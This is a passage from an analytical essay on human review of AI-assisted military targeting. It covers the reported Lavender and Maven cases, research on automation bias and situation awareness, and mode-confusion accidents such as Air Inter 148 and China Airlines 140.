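The most detailed allegation that approval became a formality concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Yuval Abraham's investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and appears in full in TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024).

By their account, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, by comparing them with known members. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found 90 percent of them correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. At its peak, the software marked 37,000 people. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a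 marked person entered the family home, which the air force could then bomb.

A senior officer identified as B. said he spent 20 seconds on each supposed junior militant and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, assuming that a woman's name must be an error, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate assessment of likely civilian deaths followed.

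If this account is accurate, it fits the argument closely. One program determined who appeared on the list and how the officer saw them, and another determined when. The officer could reject a name, but only the person's sex would lead him to do so. That check would miss most mistakes, which according to B. arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

A shortage of staff does not fully explain the 20-second reviews. Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names and finish in 16 days. Ten minutes might not be enough to establish that someone is a militant, but it would let a reviewer look at more than one fact. The officers described constant pressure from above for more targets. One, defending the practice, said junior militants weren't worth the time.

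The account also complicates the argument, because software took over only part of the judgment. The approving officer contributed almost nothing, but other people, who never considered the individual target, made many of the important judgments. Commanders accepted an error rate of 10 percent. On days when targets ran short, B. said, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and the list then filled with police and civil defence workers. People who prepared the training data had already included some civil defence workers as examples of "Hamas operatives".

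The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it completely false that these systems select targets autonomously. It says an analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. The IDF told *The Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also told *The Washington Post*, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had reduced collateral damage.

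Part of this conflict arises because the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Officers could have ignored an existing rule requiring independent examination. But the two accounts directly contradict each other on whether Lavender rated individuals. The military itself supports the second premise when it says that a related system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), suggests which physical objects an analyst should focus on. The official description has also changed. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said at the time that it used AI to select many targets in real time.

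*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but that finding is about the tools, not how long anyone spent reviewing their output. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, argues that an army needs a defined procedure for human authority whether reviewers took 20 seconds or 200. The length of the review matters less than its content, since an officer who listened to a man's voice for 200 seconds would still not know whether he was a militant.

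### Maven and the war in Iran

The United States' main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon founded that project in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

An early case comes from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, when most American sensors were watching his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. On this account, the commander made the decision to attack, but he would not have faced it without the software's detection. It is unclear what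 else he knew about the vehicle, and so how far he judged for himself.

The US used such software on a larger scale in the war that began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Hudson's essay, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system, and according to The Decoder it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

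These figures don't reveal how long anyone spent on a target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel. If 50 teams had shared the targets equally, each would have had

50 × 24 / 1,000 = 1.2 hours

for each one, and staff may have prepared some of them months earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small", but he gave no number, and the Pentagon has not published one. An official statement in March that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted praised AI for turning work that took hours or days into seconds, which could refer to collecting the information and not to reviewing it. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says only that officers "supposedly" review every target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor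 (2026).

On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Reports put the number of people killed at 156 to at least 175, most of them children. Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* that a UN fact-finding mission included the strike among what it called "indiscriminate attacks".

Whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. It also reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites *New York Times* reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-based tools, and considers human error the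 key factor. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

Accounts agree more about the information. Völkerrechtsblog's summary of the reporting says that an outdated intelligence entry labelled the school a military objective, and that staff did not sufficiently check it against newer sources. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor notes that reviewers who didn't compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread and the relevant systems did not exchange data.

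These reports support the second and third premises but give no evidence that a classifier was involved. An earlier step had fixed the description of the building, and evidence against that description existed but did not reach the people who approved the strike. If people wrote the outdated entry, though, the approvers' judgment gave way to an old human mistake, which software may have passed on faster or may have had no part in.

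Investigators may struggle to establish this even with full cooperation. Airwars reports that in February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in strikes on Iraq and Syria. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved in the strikes in Iraq. If a military doesn't record which target nominations came from software, it can't calculate how often its reviewers reject those nominations.

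### Radar, scouts and staff

Commanders relied on information selected by others long before computers. A nineteenth-century general saw little of the battlefield. Scouts chose what to report, staff officers chose which reports to pass on, and the general often had minutes to decide. The second premise applies equally to this headquarters and to the example munition. If the general still exercised judgment, filtering alone does not remove it.

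The comparison refutes any version of the argument that rests on the first two premises alone. It weakens the third premise less, because the general could ask a scout how close he had been, send another to look from the next hill, and discount reports from an officer who always exaggerated. A scout who knew what the general was worried about could also mention something nobody had asked about, such as children near the guns. The example munition's operator has none of these safeguards. But scouts lie, staff officers hide bad news, and at Minab a human analyst's warning apparently got lost among human institutions and their databases.

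The argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise, which describes particular designs and working conditions rather than divided autonomy as such. Reviewing the 38 nominations in the earlier example takes 76 minutes at two minutes each and less than 13 minutes at 20 seconds each. An enemy may sometimes force the faster pace, but an army that adopts it to carry out more strikes has chosen to give its reviewers too little time.

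Design can also supply the missing evidence. The Cove proposes that, before a strike, a legal officer should ask whether verification "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful. A person could also keep authority over where the sensors look while a machine does the looking. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) draws this separation for animals and robots in general. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and therefore don't get them. He thought that whether anyone checks the results afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine decides.

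Missed targets are the hardest to recover. In the example, the software discarded 982 objects, two of them lawful targets. A reviewer who examined 50 of the discarded objects at random would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. Over hundreds of flights, the army would learn from such samples how much its software misses and which kinds of object it tends to discard, but the samples would not help the operator during the flight.

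### When the filter has learned from examples

Older filters follow rules that engineers chose. A radar that ignores slow objects has a speed threshold that someone can look up, and the crew can learn what falls below it. Crews have still misidentified aircraft. A learned classifier derives its rule from examples. Its developers can describe the examples and measure the results, but they often can't explain why it flagged one vehicle and ignored the next. In the officers' account of Lavender, treating civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data made the software more likely to flag civilians. An officer who saw only a name and a rating could not have discovered this.

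A classifier's mistakes are also likely to recur. A scout who mistakes a threshing machine for a gun misleads one patrol, but if 500 munitions carry the same classifier, all of them may make that mistake. Sending a second munition to confirm the target therefore provides much less confirmation than sending a second scout. Changing conditions can also cause many errors at once. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those figures are old and current software is probably better, but a reviewer who had learned to trust Maven in summer would have needed to know that it was less accurate in snow.

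A classifier is easier to supervise than a scout in one respect. Before relying on it, an army can test it on 10,000 pictures whose contents are known, including some taken in snow, and measure each kind of error, whereas no scout comes with such a record. B. gave another reason for preferring software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. A classifier may well make fewer mistakes than exhausted or grieving people, but that is a reason to let it judge and doesn't show that the person approving its nominations is judging too.

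Test results apply only to the software version the army tested. A scout's habits change slowly enough for an officer to learn them, but an update can change overnight which objects a classifier confuses. The operator's experience with the old version then becomes a poor guide to the new one, even if the boxes and scores on the screen look the same.

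## Experiments on people who supervise partly automated systems

Critics of divided autonomy expect people to miss many of a machine's mistakes, while its defenders expect people to judge better when they no longer have to steer and search. Psychologists have tested both expectations since the 1990s, mostly in simulated aircraft, control rooms and cars. Few of their experiments have involved weapons, so most of the evidence applies to the example munition only by analogy.

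### Automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, such as approving a tractor as a target because the machine labelled it "armoured vehicle", and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no alert.

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated errors of commission among airline pilots in a flight simulator. Every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. Yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle in response to such an alert. An army that asks its operators how they would treat a doubtful nomination may therefore get sincere answers that don't predict what they will do.

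More accurate software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose that 10 of every 100 targets the munition nominates are wrong, and the operator catches eight of them. An update cuts the wrong nominations to three, but the operator, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only one, so two wrong strikes still get through.

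Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had students make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Students who had relied on full automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide without the system than students who had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to the shift from active to passive thinking.

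Whether automation improves judgment, as the defenders hope, depends on what operators do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, found that drivers who did other tasks were less aware of their situation with either kind of automation than when driving manually. Automating the search helps the munition's operator judge a target if the operator spends the freed time studying the road, but it may make that judgment worse if the army uses the time to assign the operator 11 more munitions.

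### Which stage to automate

Wickens and his colleagues expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that guides surgeons. More automated guidance should make surgeons faster and more accurate, but less prepared to handle its mistakes.

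In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured performance in too many ways to average directly. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which shows how well two rankings agree:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

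Suppose people use three versions of a machine, and after a failure they perform best with the least automated version, worst with the middle one and in between with the most automated. One of the three pairs has the same order in both rankings and two have the opposite order, so tau is

(1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
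| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, although results varied a lot between experiments. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Tau measures only the direction and consistency of a trend, so it doesn't show how many more mistakes people made.

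Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that the risk increases most when a machine starts to choose actions, because people who make the choice themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. But the −0.90 appears to come from two experiments, since the other four have no listed result for manual performance after a breakdown.

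The example munition automates the functions before the attack decision and leaves that decision to a person, but it also proposes the attack, which already puts it on the riskier side of the boundary. The finding better supports a design in which software marks vehicles and the operator picks one and orders the attack.

*Impact of Automation Levels in Different Information Processing Stages* (2026) reports similar results from a more recent experiment, in which 40 participants monitored and operated a submersible's buoyancy system. More automation at either the information stage or the decision and action stage improved their performance. At the decision and action stage, it also reduced the workload they reported, but their situation awareness fell.

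A 2025 air traffic control simulation with 192 participants showed that automating only the earlier stages can still be dangerous. One kind of automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and people had to separate them. Another kind separated the aircraft itself. Each participant worked with one or both kinds and experienced a single failure.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
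|---|---|---|
| Separating only | Separating | Baseline |
| Highlighting and separating | Separating | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and separating | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Reliable highlighting helped people catch the other system's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. But when the highlighting failed, many people overlooked the aircraft it had not marked, even though separating aircraft was still their job. The researchers thought participants had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. If the munition's software marked civilians near a target, an operator might similarly overlook a family that it had failed to mark.

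The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different failures. In the meta-analysis, the automation broke down completely and people had to take over a task they had stopped doing. In the simulation, people had to notice that some information was missing. The munition's operator faces a problem more like the one in the simulation. A crash of the recognition software would probably be obvious, but a wrong nomination looks much like a correct one.

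### The dispute over professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics of levels of automation, doubt that the trade-off applies to skilled people doing complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most of the results they list for these four experiments show no detectable effect. But only one of the four measured manual performance after a breakdown, so there is little evidence either way about whether the trade-off affects professionals.

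In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators on realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, with four degrees of automation, including manual work. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the predicted effect. Differences in automation accounted for about 30 percent of the relevant variation in awareness, according to figures they published earlier for what appears to be the same experiment. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

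Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that helped the crews never did.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further "out of the loop", as the lumberjack effect predicts.
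- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on failure performance.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so there was nothing to compare the failure results with.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that their doubts were still valid. For weapons, the first objection is the most damaging, because the nuclear crews had a reliable assistant while something else went wrong, whereas the munition's operator has to notice when the assistant itself is wrong. The experiment does show that automation does not always reduce a professional's awareness, and its use of real operators is a strength.

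Other studies of experts do not clearly support either side. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested expert operators in a realistic simulation with three levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that making the automation's activity visible helped people when the automation ran single components, but found no such benefit when it carried out whole procedures. Displaying the features behind a match might therefore help an operator check the munition's classifier, but may be less helpful for supervising a munition that plans its own search.

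### Experiments with targets

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) reports the closest test of leaving only weapon release to a human. Twelve pilots in a simulator steered along a set path, watched a panel of lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. In one six-minute run, the computer found and identified each target and selected a weapon, but the pilot checked its work and fired. In another, the computer also fired, and the pilot only had to count the targets the computer destroyed correctly. The pilots steered and watched the panel themselves in both runs.

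Participants reacted to the panel faster when they kept control of the weapon, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81 under full automation, but they steered slightly less accurately. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, citing performance as well as responsibility.

That recommendation goes further than the targeting results allow. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, which the pilots could hardly confuse, and in each run the computer selected the wrong weapon for one of the six targets. Pilots noticed almost all of these errors, even when the computer fired. Holding the trigger may keep a pilot alert to other tasks, but the experiment can't show whether the pilot would recognise an armoured ambulance.

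Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in 2007 in which 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, situation awareness and three measures of performance fell significantly. The missiles were highly autonomous in every case, so adding more worsened supervision without changing the automation profile of any single missile. In another 2007 experiment, Cummings and Paul Mitchell varied how much automated help military personnel had in scheduling work for several drones. The amount of help had no detectable effect on routine performance or awareness.

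Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The experiment measured both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting software's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

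Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by assuming that military personnel would do the task in much the same way. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately, which casts doubt on the earlier assumption.

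Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey. The cadets also answered at their own desks, without a queue of nominations or a commander asking for more targets.

Another difference is that respondents in these surveys formed an opinion before they saw any advice, while the example munition's operator first sees the vehicle with a box and a label already attached. The surveys therefore can't show how much the label affects what an operator sees. Having the operator name the object before the label appeared would be closer to the respondents' situation, but it would take a few more seconds per target.

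Researchers also disagree about how to remedy automation bias. Kahn and colleagues consider it mainly a matter of human factors and training. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology trace it to users, technical design and organisations, and warn that it erodes a user's ability to control a system meaningfully. The broader account fits the munition better, because training cannot help an operator see a red cross on the far side of a vehicle.

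### Measuring control itself

Performance and awareness are only parts of meaningful human control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it more directly in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, using the four design properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. In a driving simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. The car controlled its own speed, and the driver and the software divided the steering in one of two ways.

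In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the software turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel how the software was steering and continuously correct it. In *traded control*, the software steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely, and it took control back soon after the driver stopped pushing. Each person drove four times with each arrangement. On every drive, the software failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning the driver.

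The researchers recorded reaction times, steering forces and how close the car came to a crash. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood them and whether they felt responsible, among other things. At the end, they wrote about what had strengthened or weakened these impressions.

Drivers did better under shared control than under traded control. They reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster, used less force and kept a safer margin from the motorcyclist. They also tended to report more control, although the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. A level of automation would not easily capture the difference between the two arrangements, because the software performed the same function in both and only the way drivers could influence it changed.

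Drivers' ratings of how much control they felt did not match the control measured from their behaviour. The researchers expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.014). The data confirmed only one of the researchers' 15 predictions about how behaviour would relate to ratings, which was that drivers felt less understood when they and the software pushed the wheel in opposite directions.

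George and colleagues thought it unlikely that feeling in control had made drivers complacent, because shared control produced both stronger feelings of control and faster reactions. That doesn't quite rule out complacency, since their analysis had already adjusted for the type of steering, and complacency could still explain differences among drives of the same type. They suggest instead that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, and a big correction feels more like being in control. A munition's operator who aborts a dive at the last second might likewise remember the abort as proof of control, although aborting earlier would have been safer.

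The ratings of understanding are even harder to trust. The software followed a pre-recorded path and could not adapt to anyone, so it never understood any driver. Drivers felt understood when its steering happened to match theirs. Similarly, they felt responsible in both arrangements after the researchers had told them to intervene if the car behaved unsafely. An army could probably make its operators feel responsible in the same way without giving them better pictures or more time.

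The mismatch was reversed in the nuclear simulator, where crews scored higher on the awareness test with more automation but rated themselves as further out of the loop. Questionnaires can reveal frustration or confusion that timing measurements miss, but an operator's confidence or worry is not good evidence of how much control that person has. For the munition, inserting proposals known to be wrong would measure the operator's ability to catch errors more directly.

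### What the experiments have not tested

Most of the evidence comes from students and short simulator sessions, with no lives at stake. Hancock's automated runs lasted six minutes and the driving study's main trials involved about 14 minutes of driving, while a loitering munition can circle for hours. Hancock warned that real targets appear less often than his did, so short sessions may miss the effects of long, uneventful watching.

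Failures also tend to be far more common in experiments than in use. The driving software failed on every automated drive, and the researchers had warned participants that it might. If people become less careful as software becomes more reliable, such experiments probably overestimate how many rare mistakes an operator would catch. But testing realistic error rates takes a long time. If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and each nomination takes two minutes to judge, an operator has to spend 200 minutes judging 100 of them to encounter about five mistakes.

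Researchers usually vary the automation of one task and keep the others fixed, which leaves the largest gap in the evidence on divided autonomy. Hancock's pilots always steered by hand, so we cannot tell from his results whether a person who neither steers nor searches judges targets as well as one who does both. The air traffic simulation combined two kinds of automation, but both applied to the same task.

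A direct test would require human approval in every version of the munition and independently vary whether navigation and search are manual or automated, giving four designs. If operators rejected 90 percent of wrong nominations with one design and 80 percent with another, researchers would need about 200 wrong nominations per design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each operator saw five wrong nominations, the experiment would need 40 operators per design, or 160 in all, and more if some operators were much better than others.

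## Mode confusion between subsystems

In most of these experiments, people knew how the machine would respond to them and had to decide how far to trust it. People can also be wrong about how a machine will respond, especially when its subsystems change settings during use. A mode is a setting that determines how a subsystem responds to commands and events. A mode error occurs when a person does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, Sarter and Woods take this definition from earlier research on simple devices such as word processors. An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator was counting on.

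Sarter and Woods studied airline pilots in computerised cockpits and found the older idea of mode error too narrow. A word processor does nothing until someone presses a key, so a mode error requires an action. A flight computer can carry out a long series of tasks and change modes on its own, so a pilot who has lost track of it can also go wrong by doing nothing. Pilots therefore need to know more than the current mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what comes next.

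### Confusion, bias and malfunction

Suppose the example munition destroys a tractor. If its software labelled the tractor "armoured vehicle" and the operator approved the strike despite a clear picture of a tractor, the cause was probably automation bias. If the lock that should prevent a dive without approval broke, the cause was a malfunction. If the lock worked as designed, but the munition was in a setting that required no approval and the operator believed approval was required, the cause was mode confusion. In that case, the operator was wrong about the munition's setting and may never have formed an opinion about the tractor.

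An army could test for automation bias by inserting false nominations, and for a broken lock by inspecting the munition. A weapon could pass both checks and still leave its operators confused about which mode it is in. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a textbook on human error, attributes mode error to a combination of a person who loses track of the setting and a machine that interprets the same input differently depending on that setting.

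### Sixty-four combinations

An older machine often had one overall setting and one place to display it. Sarter and Woods point out that in newer systems each subsystem may have its own modes, with indicators spread across several displays. The table gives four plausible settings for each of three subsystems in a munition like the one in the example.

| Subsystem | Settings |
|---|---|
| Navigation | Transit, search, circle, dive |
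| Recognition | Off, wide scan, close-up, tracking |
| Engagement | Locked, approval, veto, automatic |

In the "locked" setting, the munition cannot attack. With "approval", it attacks only after the operator agrees, and with "veto" it attacks after 30 seconds unless the operator objects. With "automatic", it doesn't wait for anyone. The example munition has used only the first two so far, but a manufacturer could put all four in the software and let each army choose. The number of combinations is

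4 × 4 × 4 = 64

A fourth subsystem with four settings would raise the number of combinations from 64 to 256. Each combination can have a different automation profile, so a profile printed in a brochure may describe only one of them.

Many of the 64 combinations make no sense, such as a dive with recognition switched off. Designers can exclude these with rules called interlocks.

| Rule added | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
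|---|---|---|
| In transit, recognition is off and engagement is locked | 15 | 49 |
| A dive requires tracking and an engagement setting other than "locked" | 13 | 36 |
| Whenever recognition is off, engagement is locked | 6 | 30 |
| The "veto" and "automatic" settings are removed | 14 | 16 |

The last rule helps the operator most because, in all 16 remaining combinations, the munition either cannot attack or needs approval. The operator therefore doesn't have to remember which of three rules governs an attack.

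Interlocks can also surprise operators, depending on how the software enforces them. If an operator orders the munition into transit while recognition is running, the software can reject the order, or it can carry it out and switch recognition off. Switching recognition off automatically is more convenient, but the command then changes a subsystem that the operator did not mention. An operator who later orders a new search may not realise that recognition is still off.

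Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, use the term "indirect mode changes" for mode changes that happen without a command. These are one of six design features that Nancy Leveson's research group associates with mode confusion; the others are ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, poor feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an invented flight computer, loosely based on a real one, that levels the aircraft off if it goes too fast during a descent. The pilot sees a message about the speed limit, but the mode display does not change.

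Even a deliberate command can change a system's mode indirectly. Sarter and Woods describe three ways to enter the Airbus A320's "open descent" mode, in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores programmed altitude limits. One way is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Making the same selection a little earlier has a different result. Sarter and Woods believe that this contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. In a munition, a lost link, a low battery or a target that disappears behind smoke could similarly change what the next command does.

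### Comparing the operator's model with the machine

Leveson, Asaf Degani and the computer scientist John Rushby developed related methods for finding such traps before a machine is used. Each method compares how the machine behaves with what its operator has reason to expect. The operator's understanding of the machine is bound to be simpler than the machine itself, but this does no harm as long as the operator can correctly predict what the machine will do next.

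Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, uses a computer to compare how a machine behaves with how its operator expects it to behave. An analyst lists the machine's modes and how each command or event changes them, then writes a shorter list of what an operator would plausibly believe about them, for example after reading the training manual. The computer runs both lists through every possible sequence of commands and events and reports any sequence after which the two lists don't match.

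Rushby's example comes from a NASA simulator study of an MD-88 airliner. The crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet and armed a "capture" function to level the aircraft there. As the aircraft approached that altitude, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture function, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Moments earlier, the adjustment would have done only that, but now it also cancelled the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Rushby's program found this sequence in a quarter of a second.

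Fixing the design was harder than finding the fault. Leveson and Everett Palmer had proposed keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby tested this repair, the program found a new surprise, in which a pilot who pressed "altitude hold" during the climb would unintentionally disarm the capture function. He reversed that part of the repair, and the program found another surprise, which involved pressing the capture button twice. The machine and the pilot's model agreed in every case only after he made the software ignore that button during levelling-off.

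Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, who sometimes misremembers whether the capture function is armed. A light showing its state prevented every surprise, as long as the pilot checked it before each action. Real pilots under pressure may not check, and Rushby acknowledges that his method does not cover excessive demands on attention. The method also depends on a realistic guess at what operators believe. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer method from Leveson's group that covers organisations and safety culture as well as software.

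### Air Inter 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 hit Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had prepared to land on runway 23, but according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, they accepted an approach to runway 05 when they were already close to its starting point.

The subsystems involved were the autopilot's vertical guidance and the panel pilots used to control it. The guidance had two descent modes, one for a vertical speed in feet per minute and one for an angle in degrees. Pilots entered both values in the same display, and Sarter and Woods note that they looked almost alike there. The approach called for about 800 feet per minute, or an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives its altitude when it hit the mountain as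 2,620 feet, at a point where it would normally have been at 4,300 feet.

Nobody established that the crew believed they had set an angle of 3.3 degrees, though the mistake is easy to understand if they did. The captain may have forgotten to change from vertical speed to angle. Adenot and Nehme's *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* describes another hypothesis, that he meant to use vertical speed but dialled 3.3 out of habit, having worked out that angle during the briefing. The French commission of investigation's findings are in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the commission thought the design of the controls could have contributed, but could not rule out a fault in the panel, which would make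 the accident at least partly a malfunction.

The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system. French rules did not require one, and Flight International reports that Air Inter had chosen not to fit one because the system gave many false alarms.

### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, the pilots and autopilot of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, worked against each other until the aircraft stalled at Nagoya, Japan. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reported on it in 1996.

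The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered a lever that commands a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs. The engines gained thrust and the aircraft rose above its planned path. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend, which moved the elevators on the tail. To make the aircraft climb, the autopilot moved the larger horizontal stabiliser the other way, to its limit. When the captain took over and tried to go around, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled.

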